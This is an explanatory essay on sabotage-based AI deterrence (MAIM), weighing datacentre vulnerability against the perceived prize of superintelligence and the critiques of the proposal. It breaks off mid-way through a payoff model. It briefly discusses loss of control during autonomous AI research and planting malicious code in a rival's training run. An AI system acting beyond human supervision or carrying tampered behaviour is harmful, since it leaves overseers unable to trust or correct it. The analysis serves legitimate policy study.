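# Sabotage-based AI deterrence and the size of the AI prize

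## What sabotage-based deterrence proposes

Sabotage-based AI deterrence is the idea that states can keep one another from dominating AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. It borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects an attack to bring devastating retaliation. The targets would be the datacentres where developers train AI systems, the chips inside them and the models under development, a much narrower set than cities and armies.

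The best-known proposal for sabotage-based deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They define MAIM as a regime in which rivals respond with preventive sabotage to any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without inviting its own destruction. Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The other two are keeping weaponizable AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen states' own economies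 and armed forces.

Whether such a threat would keep the peace depends on two things that are easily confused, vulnerability and stakes. Vulnerability is the chance that an attack actually stops an AI project. The stakes include the prize, which is what a state expects to gain by being first to the most powerful AI, and the harm its rivals expect to suffer if it gets there. Because the prize is a matter of perception, a president who believes it is decisive will act on that belief whether or not it is true. Kluth's September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins".

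### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the current situation. They argue that sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers already live under the threat of it. To keep this situation stable, they recommend that states make their likely responses clear in advance, build large datacentres away from cities so that an attack on one would kill few people, and open their projects to some form of inspection. In a Q&A attached to the paper, they deny that they are advocating attacks.

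Readers have interpreted this mixture differently. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the paper as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, reads it more practically, saying in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* that it is "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action".

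The claim that MAIM already exists looks premature. In *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why, beyond export controls, there are not yet threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. One possible answer is that no project had come close enough to dominance to provoke any. Hendrycks himself has since described the default as "unstructured preemption", in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). MAIM's measures would convert this default into something more stable, so on that account states still have to build MAIM.

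### What a racing state could win

Hendrycks and his co-authors use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry most about reaching it through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, which he expects to take months and to be visible to outsiders. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this sharply from AI-assisted research, in which people still direct the work.

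The recursion matters to the argument because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. Critics have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the first country to automate its AI research could gain a lead that ordinary research would never allow, and note that most leading AI companies are planning for this.

A recursion also raises the risk of loss of control, in which a developer can no longer control its AI system and both the developer and its rivals are harmed. During a recursion, AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors, with very little human supervision. Other states, even allies, would therefore have reason to object whatever the racing state's intentions.

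Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish two levels of advantage that a developer could gain if it keeps control. A state with subnuclear dominance could win conflicts below the nuclear level, but its rivals' nuclear weapons would still protect them from conquest. A state with a strategic monopoly would have a lead so large that it cancels its rivals' nuclear deterrents and leaves them subject to its will. Hendrycks and Khoja say a superintelligent research force might produce advanced missile defences, new kinds of drones and comprehensively destructive cyberweapons, but they put more weight on the general ability to invent and field such things faster than anyone else.

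The case for desperate measures is much stronger against a strategic monopoly than against subnuclear dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that many ordinary military imbalances are harmful but bearable, and states have often lived with them. The case therefore depends heavily on which level of advantage a government thinks its rival is about to reach, and the government will probably have to guess.

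### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack that aims to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and they rank the options by severity. The least severe is espionage, which damages nothing but lets a state learn what its rival is building and how far along it is. Covert sabotage is next: the attacker secretly spoils the work, and the developer may not know whether it has suffered an attack or a fault. Overt cyberattacks give up concealment for greater effect. Kinetic attacks, which rank higher still, use physical force against datacentres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The most severe option is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

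Abecassis argues for proceeding in steps because this gives the racing state repeated chances to back down and lets the attacker, who cannot know beforehand which measures will work, try the milder ones first. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the steps provide information. A state that pays to harden its project against sabotage has less to spend on research, and if it also ignores every demand for talks, its rivals can infer what it wants.

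Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the intelligence recursion as the trigger for the ladder. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could react. He also doubts there will be a clear moment to react to, since AI takes over research work gradually and a government could approach the line without ever obviously crossing it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it, and that deterrence has often worked without exact lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory can be automated out of public view.

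### Denial, punishment and prevention

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial persuades an opponent that its effort will fail, for example by arming an ally so that an invasion would stall. Punishment, such as the threat of economic sanctions, persuades the opponent that it will end up worse off even if the effort succeeds. Most of the MAIM ladder works by denial, because the racing state stands to lose the project itself, but broader hostilities are punishment. Abecassis emphasizes this shift from denial to punishment because specialists often regard denial, where it is credible, as more stable and less escalatory. If sabotage could only slow a project down, MAIM would have to rely on punishment.

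MAIM also differs from MAD in its timing. Under MAD, a state retaliates after it has been attacked. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project is preventive, because the state acts before its rival has attacked anybody, expecting that rival to be much stronger later. The original paper's conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response", which blurs this distinction, but Hendrycks and Khoja say explicitly that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it "preemption", but strategists usually keep that word for a strike against an attack that is about to begin, so "preventive" fits better when the feared project is months or years from completion.

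If a MAIM threat fails to deter a rival, the state that made it has to open hostilities in peacetime, based on a prediction about what the rival's research will lead to. A government would need a very strong motive to do that, whereas under MAD it carries out the policy by doing nothing.

Abecassis defines two further terms that recur throughout the debate. Credibility is whether the racing state believes that its rival is able and willing to carry out the attack. Potency is whether the attack would harm the racing state enough to outweigh what it hopes to gain. A threat can have one without the other. For example, a government could credibly threaten to set a project back by a fortnight, but a state that expected to dominate the world would hardly care. If the government instead threatened nuclear war over a single datacentre, the harm would outweigh almost any gain, but the racing state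 would be unlikely to believe the threat.

### Two related proposals

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares four possible futures. One is a broader regime called Threat of Sabotage, and the paper treats MAIM as a version of it. States in this regime keep their AI capabilities low because each expects interference if it goes too far, and the regime could arise without a treaty. Its stability depends on how well states can see into one another's projects, how capable they are of sabotage, and the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Rivals have to notice and respond within that time.

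One of the conditions is awkward because security at the leading AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and interfere. Barnett and Scher are unsure that the regime would hold, and they rate its risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as moderate. They prefer what they call an Off Switch, in which states would agree to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work and would eventually use it. They also point out that two states could credibly promise not to dominate each other and still rush to superintelligence for the economic rewards.

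The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a later extension of MAIM, builds the threat of sabotage into an institution. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few monitored sites in remote areas and develop AI there on its members' behalf. Members would hold remote off-switches, which perhaps thirty per cent of them could trigger together. States with the military means could still strike the sites if somebody took control of the organisation. France, Britain and the European Union would start the coalition and press reluctant powers to join, partly by announcing, in deliberately ambiguous terms, what might cause them to intervene.

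That plan makes AI projects easier to stop by design. It also changes the prize, because members would share the technologies that the common AI produced, so a state could get some of the gains without beating anyone. MAIM in its original form leaves the prize as it is and is meant to make trying to win it hopeless.

### The two claims underneath

MAIM assumes that sabotage is feasible and that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write of the "relative ease" with which a state could disrupt a destabilising AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

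The threat of sabotage works only if both claims are true. Rivals would have no reason to attack fragile AI projects if they didn't much mind losing the race. If they were desperate not to lose but the projects could survive any attack, they could not credibly threaten denial, only punishment. Stability also requires states to see the threat and decide against racing, so that nobody has to carry it out.

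Hendrycks and Khoja fairly clearly think that stability comes from AI projects staying visible and vulnerable to rivals. They write that escalation is unavoidable among rational states that take no cooperative measures, which implies that high stakes lead to conflict and that something else must restrain states.

One could also argue that deterrence depends mostly on the stakes. Attacking a rival superpower's most valuable industry is dangerous, and a government would probably risk it only if the alternative looked like subjugation. A threat to bomb datacentres over a two-year commercial advantage would be hard to believe, however exposed the datacentres were. Yet the larger the prize appears, the more sabotage the racing state will tolerate to win it. If stability depends mainly on the datacentres' vulnerability, hardening or dispersing them could undermine it. But if the stakes matter more,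 deterrence could weaken without any change to the datacentres, because governments came to believe that a lead in AI was worth less than they had thought.

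## The argument that AI projects are vulnerable enough to deter

The argument that vulnerability supports deterrence starts with the physical size of AI projects. Developers train the most advanced systems on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large datacentres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these buildings are so big and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional weapons.

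Computer security at the laboratories is weak too. Hendrycks and Khoja call it "remarkably lax", and several of MAIM's critics agree. In *Against racing to AGI*, a philosophical critique of the race to build human-level AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale whose upper levels mean security against well-resourced states. They describe this rating as the general view, and doubt that any quick fix could raise companies to level four or five within a few months. A foreign intelligence service that can break in and copy a model can probably sabotage it too.

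Chips are another weak point. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Chips already installed would keep running during a blockade, so it would hurt a project that still has to grow much more than one that is nearly finished.

A developer could fix most of these weaknesses eventually. Hendrycks and Khoja's main point is that doing so in the near term would divert a lot of time and effort from the race. A state therefore has to choose between risking falling behind while it hardens everything and staying exposed to sabotage. This is the strongest part of the argument because it only requires defending datacentres to be slow compared with the race, not impossible.

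Iran's attacks in March 2026 showed how exposed ordinary commercial datacentres are. While striking other targets in the United Arab Emirates, Iran damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones hit two sites in the Emirates directly and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure. TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026) lists structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) reports that the sites went offline, interrupting banking and payments. Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged". According to The Nation (Thailand), two of Amazon's three datacentre hubs in the region were still significantly impaired on 3 March,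 while the third was working normally apart from some indirect effects.

The damage in the Gulf supports only limited conclusions. The sites ran cloud services for businesses, which cloud companies spread over separate hubs so that customers can survive the loss of one. A training run concentrated on a single campus would have less backup, so the same damage might disrupt it more. On the other hand, Iran was already bombing the Emirates, which have no nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on American soil in peacetime would take far more resolve, and the damage in the Gulf doesn't show whether China has it. Similarly, Delaney argues that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, further attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish.

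### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

Nobody designed AI projects to be easy to sabotage, and developers could make sabotage harder over time. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore ask states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney says a government that prefers MAIM to an American race should, among other things, not pursue level five on the security scale, so that rivals can see into American projects and have milder options than missiles.

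There is a precedent for the seemingly perverse idea of a state leaving its most valuable technology exposed on purpose. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted each side's defences against incoming nuclear missiles to two sites, later cut to one. The fear was that a country with good defences might think it could strike first and survive the reply, and that its opponent would build more missiles to get through. Leaving most cities undefended gave each government some assurance that the other wouldn't start a nuclear war. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In the MAIM version of this reasoning, a deeply buried or heavily secured datacentre is like a missile defence system, because it would let a state make a bid for dominance without fear of interference.

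The parallel is weaker than it first looks, because the treaty left cities exposed, not weapons. Both superpowers hid missiles in submarines and buried them in silos so that they would survive an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, argues that MAIM therefore inverts the real logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. MAIM exposes the AI projects with which states are competing. Strategists generally regarded exposed weapons as dangerous, since their owner might feel pressure to use them before losing them. A government with an exposed AI project might likewise rush to finish it, particularly if Mazarr is right that whichever side reached superintelligence before being hit could then prevent the attack.

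A defender of MAIM could answer that an unfinished AI project can't be fired at anybody, so the pressure is less acute than it was with missiles on the launch pad. That seems right for a project years from completion, but it is much less reassuring for one weeks away, when rivals would be most tempted to attack.

The missile defence treaty was also easier to check, because each side could use satellites to spot the other's missile defence sites and the large radars they needed. Satellites could probably also spot somebody digging a datacentre into a mountain, but they can't see better cyber defences. Developers have good reasons to want those defences anyway, since criminals and terrorists would like to steal their models too. A promise not to harden AI projects would therefore be difficult to define and even more difficult to check.

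### Sabotage before the fact

The best-known list of objections is in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, both then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They describe seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable and find that AI sabotage lacks or may lack them. They doubt that a victim of sabotage would know whom to punish, as a state under nuclear attack would, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. They also doubt that sabotage would be as reliable as a nuclear reply, which is almost certain to cause devastation. Nobody has tried to stop a frontier AI project by force, and the attempt could fail.

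Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that these objections apply the standards of retaliation to MAIM. A state that acts before it is attacked doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. Nor does anyone need to know who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects its project to fail has a reason to hold back regardless of who the saboteur is. They add that MAD has lasted even though its textbook assumptions were often in doubt.

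This answers the objection about retaliation, but it is only half convincing on attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to send a message. They suggest that if all other communication fails, a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival would learn very little from an unexplained fault in a training run. Its engineers might blame a bug, or its government might blame the wrong country.

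Secrecy does have an advantage for the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would run a serious risk by openly disabling an American project, because America has warned that it might respond to cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. If China could hide its role, it would run less risk, and its threat would be easier to believe. But the attack would no longer serve as a warning. A government could partly get around this by announcing its general policy and leaving particular attacks unclaimed, though the announcement would make it the obvious suspect.

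The reply does not remove the doubt about reliability, and may even strengthen it. Nuclear retaliation can miss many of its targets and still be catastrophic, but sabotage has to stop a particular project before it succeeds. If the sabotage fails, the attacker may soon face a much stronger and angrier opponent. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government that isn't confident its sabotage would work might be deterred from trying it.

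Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that the threat can be useful without being certain. If a rival ties its threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a developer has a reason to choose safer ones. Even David Abecassis, who is sceptical of MAIM, concedes in his essay for MIRI that governments are often risk-averse. A leader who saw a high chance of losing an enormous investment might decline to race, even if the prize were large enough to make racing look worthwhile on average. This is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on the leader's temperament.

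### What rivals can see

A state can only sabotage a dangerous project in time if it knows the project is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks this requirement is MAIM's critical weakness. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that governments would mostly watch computing power, chips and datacentres, which may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and satellites can't detect them. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had on theirs. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

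Arnold also worries that a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood it clearly. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some across several sites, and intelligence services would have to follow them all. Spying is also dangerous, because a spy checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing secrets to get ahead.

Governments could misjudge a rival's AI progress in either direction. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips, then sabotaging what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. American analysts might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late. If leaders believe that missing a real threat would mean permanent subjugation, they will tend to accept many unnecessary attacks. Arnold describes a possible feedback loop in which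 each side considers an early attack because it expects the other to be considering one.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had raised a similar concern. They feared that states would attack prematurely, on poor intelligence, because nobody could tell when a rival's project had become critical. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely but deny that MAIM causes this risk. They argue that any race to superintelligence would create the same fears, with or without a doctrine. A country such as Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They present MAIM as a way to reduce the danger, since it would add talks, checks on chip locations and AI-assisted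 inspections of datacentres.

Arnold objects that some of the tools for inspections don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Abecassis finds the reasoning circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspectors, but without inspectors the threatening state can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could threaten other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis thinks that this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

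The threat of sabotage could well make AI projects harder to watch, though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that giving up on MAIM wouldn't make them any easier to watch. If visible progress invites an attack, a government has a strong reason to hide it, and Arnold expects states to spread disinformation that understates their progress. The size of the datacentres doesn't help observers much, because a large campus is easy to find but may look the same from outside whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI.

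### Delaying a project and stopping it

Even if a state identifies the right project and attacks it successfully, the project may recover. Abecassis points out that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could then restore the last version saved before it began. Attacks on the hardware are limited because the chips may vary in design and belong to several operators, who could stop a spreading attack simply by switching off the power. He expects either kind of sabotage to slow a project down without ending it.

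Abecassis has seen tabletop exercises in which participants play the governments and companies involved. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and games reflect what their players and designers already believe, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

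A project that loses its main datacentre can still keep its trained model, because a model is a set of files, known as its weights, and the developer can store copies elsewhere. The researchers also still know what they learned while building it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the developer could rebuild the datacentre or move the training to another one, and that advances in distributed training may make any single site less important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips don't depend on having a big cluster in a particular place, so sabotage would do little to stop those improvements. After enough of them, a developer might surpass today's most advanced AI without a giant datacentre. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not halt it for good.

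This helps to explain why experts disagree sharply about whether AI is an easy target. Delaney describes computing power as very centralised at present and relatively easy to destroy. Mazarr says that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because interrupting one training run might take an attack on a single campus, while preventing a determined government from resuming it elsewhere could mean attacking most of the country's computing infrastructure.

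Delaney mentions two kinds of attack that might do more lasting damage. One is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics over a huge area and might set AI development back by years. But that would be a nuclear attack on an entire country, a far greater escalation than sabotaging a laboratory. In the other, a state could plant malicious code in a rival's training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the rival unable to trust its own models with military tasks. Going back to a saved copy wouldn't solve the problem if the rival didn't know when the tampering had begun.

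However, a delay may be all the attacker needs. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If sabotage delayed the American project by six months while Chinese work continued, the United States would lose its lead and probably any hope of a strategic monopoly. One defender of MAIM, in a comment beneath their article, argues that even stealing a model's weights counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, the saved copies and surviving know-how don't matter very much, because the attack doesn't have to destroy everything the rival has.

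The arithmetic holds only if sabotage delays just one side. If both states sabotage each other equally, as they often did in Abecassis's exercises, both slow down and the gap between them may not change. The leader might also respond to the first attack by dispersing its project, which would make the next attack less effective.

A delay is worth less to a state that mainly fears loss of control, because the same developer may be about to run the same experiment six months later. The extra time is valuable only if somebody uses it to make the technology safer or to negotiate, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider possible. In December 2025, Delaney estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that these dynamics would slow AI development by at least six months.

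### Why a larger prize makes projects harder to attack

A state partly chooses how vulnerable its datacentres are, because it can pay to make them less vulnerable. How much it will pay depends on what it expects to gain from AI.

Suppose a state expects an attack on its AI project, and hardening would cut the attack's chance of success from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. If the state values the project at $100 billion, that 30-point reduction is worth up to $30 billion to it. If it believes the project will bring world dominance, which it values at $10 trillion, the same protection is worth up to $3 trillion. Tunnels and duplicate sites that would be absurdly expensive for a commercial product could then look cheap to the state.

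The example shows why basing MAIM on vulnerability alone is risky, because the projects that most alarm other states are also the ones their owners have the most reason to protect. The evidence that today's datacentres are exposed comes from facilities built mostly for commercial purposes, and it may not apply to a government project that its leaders regard as decisive.

Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly reply that even a state with a limitless budget would need time to excavate, install cooling and rebuild its security, and that its rivals could advance or attack in the meantime. It therefore matters how quickly a project can be hardened relative to the pace of AI progress. If superintelligence were two years away, a government might be unable to protect a major project properly. With ten years it could do a great deal, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to rise as the stakes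 become clearer. The work itself could be provocative, since a rival that saw it would know that its chance to attack was running out.

A larger prize doesn't automatically favour the defender, because a government that fears subjugation will also spend more on hackers and missiles and accept more danger in using them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the resources of great powers are fairly evenly matched, which makes the balance between attack and defence especially important. For cyberattacks, they regard AI's effect on that balance as unknown. AI could help intruders break in, but a leading developer might also use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its own systems until even a major state struggled to get through.

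Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a deterrence regime like MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile attack. States would lose the milder options that could serve as a warning first. They imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular datacentre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the state considers firing missiles at the datacentre, which would risk nuclear war over a mistake. They also doubt that cyberattacks can currently do severe, targeted damage reliably, since there have been few very effective ones even in wars between capable states.

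RAND researchers favour hardening and dispersal anyway, as part of a strategy that relies on resilience instead of mutual threats. Mazarr takes this approach, as do Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe arises when states harden their projects and their rivals still feel compelled to stop them. It could also arise with some rivals and not others. If American defences kept out Russian hackers but not Chinese ones, China would still have its milder options, while Russia would have to choose between missiles and accepting whatever the United States built.

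## The argument that high stakes both create and defeat the threat

Exposed datacentres give a government the means to attack a rival's AI project, but the motive comes from fear of what the rival would do if it won. A larger prize increases that fear, which could make the threat of sabotage more credible. It also makes winning more attractive to the rival, which could make the rival more willing to ignore the threat.

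### The motive to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study this motive in detail. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states to go to war. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. They leave technical forecasting to others and ask what would happen politically if rapid progress continued.

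Their framework has four variables. The first is the shift in the balance of power that a government expects, including its size, speed and permanence. The second is how well a preventive attack would work, and the third is how much the attacker would lose by launching it. The fourth is whether the government thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because it expects a war or because it expects extreme demands once the rival is stronger. This fourth variable explains why Britain, for example, would be very unlikely to bomb American datacentres even if it expected American AI to transform the world. Burdette and Demelash then apply the framework to three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might build.

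They find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. This supports the view that high stakes give governments a motive to attack, but not that high stakes are enough to make them do so. A frightened government also has to believe that force would work and that it could bear the consequences, which depends partly on vulnerability.

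Burdette and Demelash still judge war unlikely in absolute terms. Hendrycks and his co-authors are much more confident that rivals would resort to sabotage. No state has had AGI, so both judgements rest on reasoning about situations nobody has observed. The comparison between more and less dangerous situations is probably more reliable than any estimate of the overall risk.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version of the study that RAND published, concludes that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is awkward for MAIM, which relies on a state that is behind attacking the leader before it wins. A plausible explanation is that the state with AGI would have better weapons and a weaker opponent, whereas the state behind would have to attack a strong opponent because of a forecast. If that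 is right, the winner might use force to keep everyone else from catching up, which gives each state another reason to race.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that the risk of attack falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, since states that are behind would feel they had time to catch up. He thinks the outcome probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will be as powerful as its developers hope. Anyone advising these leaders faces a dilemma, because keeping them ignorant seems indefensible but convincing them could make war more likely.

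The dilemma is sharper for supporters of MAIM, because the threat depends on the rival being frightened. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should try to make China more aware of the dangers of racing to superintelligence. That would be hard to do without also drawing attention to the prize. A Chinese official who became convinced that superintelligence could make America dominant might reasonably conclude that it could do the same for China.

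According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), its researchers built a game, Breakwater, to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. The researchers treat the early plays as a source of hypotheses, which is sensible because players don't face the consequences of a real war.

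### The temptation to race anyway

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a delay would be enough to deter a government that accepted the account of the stakes in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because such a government would want superintelligence very badly. He therefore expects MAIM to rely on punishment instead, at a much greater risk of escalation.

He concedes that cautious leaders might still hold back, but gives several reasons not to count on it. Superintelligence would be unprecedented, and fear, ambition or domestic politics could lead normally careful people to gamble. Private companies also do most of the work, so the race continues if governments do nothing, whereas in a nuclear standoff doing nothing keeps the peace. A government that wants to stay out of a race would have to stop its own companies, and it might let them continue for fear that interfering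 would cost it the lead.

This analysis probably underrates the effect of delay in a close race, where a setback of a few months could cost the leader its chance of a monopoly. The threat of sabotage is therefore stronger when the competitors are nearly level, but that is also when each has the most reason to think it could win.

A related objection is that a state loses about as much by giving in to MAIM as by being sabotaged. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluates MAIM as an analogue of nuclear deterrence, but the two differ greatly in this respect. During the Cold War, a superpower could expect to lose its cities if it attacked and keep them if it held back. A state that gives in to MAIM loses its chance of superintelligence. If it races and its rivals sabotage the project, it loses that same chance, plus the money it spent.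 The threat of sabotage therefore gives it little reason to stop.

The losses from sabotage and from stopping aren't exactly equal. Sabotage could destroy datacentres that a country also uses for ordinary business, and it could escalate into a wider conflict. More importantly, America might get something in return for stopping. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. America would then give up the prize but no longer have to fear that China would win it. But if China kept racing, stopping could be America's worst option. The objection is therefore much stronger against a threat made alone than against one that comes with an offer of mutual limits.

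### The infinite jackpot

The "Jackpot Jinx" argument extends this temptation to an infinite prize. It starts with nuclear deterrence, scoring outcomes from −100 for a country's annihilation to 100 for its flourishing. For AI, each of two states can cooperate by developing it at a moderate pace, defect by racing to superintelligence, or attack the other's project. The winner of the race receives ∞, and the other state receives β, which could be anything from −100 to nearly as much as the winner gets. Defecting then beats cooperating, and even attacking looks better than cooperating.

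The infinite payoff produces this result by itself. Any chance of it, even one in a billion, is worth more than any finite loss, so no threat could deter anybody. But the same arithmetic makes a project with a 1 per cent chance of success as attractive as one with a 90 per cent chance, because both have infinite expected value. It would also justify accepting any finite loss to attack a rival if the attack slightly improved the attacker's chance of winning. The table therefore can't show whether states would race, attack or do both.

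Finite numbers give a more useful answer. Suppose that cooperation is worth 50 to each state. A state whose rivals stop its bid ends up at −50, because it has wasted its investment and made enemies. To keep things simple, suppose also that the bid succeeds unless sabotage stops it, and that the state goes by the average outcome. The threat then has to be this reliable to make cooperation the better choice:

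| Value of winning | Chance that sabotage must succeed |
|---|---:|
| 200 | above 60% |
| 1,000 | above 90.5% |
| 10,000 | above 99% |

A larger prize makes deterrence harder but not, as the jackpot argument concludes, impossible. Still, the threatened sabotage would have to work 99 times in 100, which would be difficult for hackers who have never attempted anything similar.

The table also depends on how bad the punishment can be. If winning is worth 1,000 and a failed bid ends in annihilation, scored at −100, the threat still needs about an 86 per cent chance of working. If the government scores annihilation at −10,000, a 9 per cent chance is enough. The Jackpot Jinx assumes an unlimited prize and a limited disaster, so its conclusion follows from its choice of scale. Most leaders would probably care at least as much about losing their own country as about ruling all the others.

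The threat's credibility also depends on β, which is uncertain. If the losing state would share in the abundance, it has little reason to attack and its threat would be hard to believe, but the threat is believable if the state would get something close to −100. An enormous prize for the winner doesn't determine what happens to the loser, so a state could be overwhelmingly tempted to race even when its rivals have less reason to stop it.

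### Racing at an expected loss

A state might also race when it expects the result to be bad. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches this conclusion with a finite prize. In his model, two states can each deploy AGI at a cost of *I*. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developer intends, and it produces benefits worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses *D*. More time on safety research raises π, with diminishing returns.

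The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. If *S* is the follower's share of the benefits, their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

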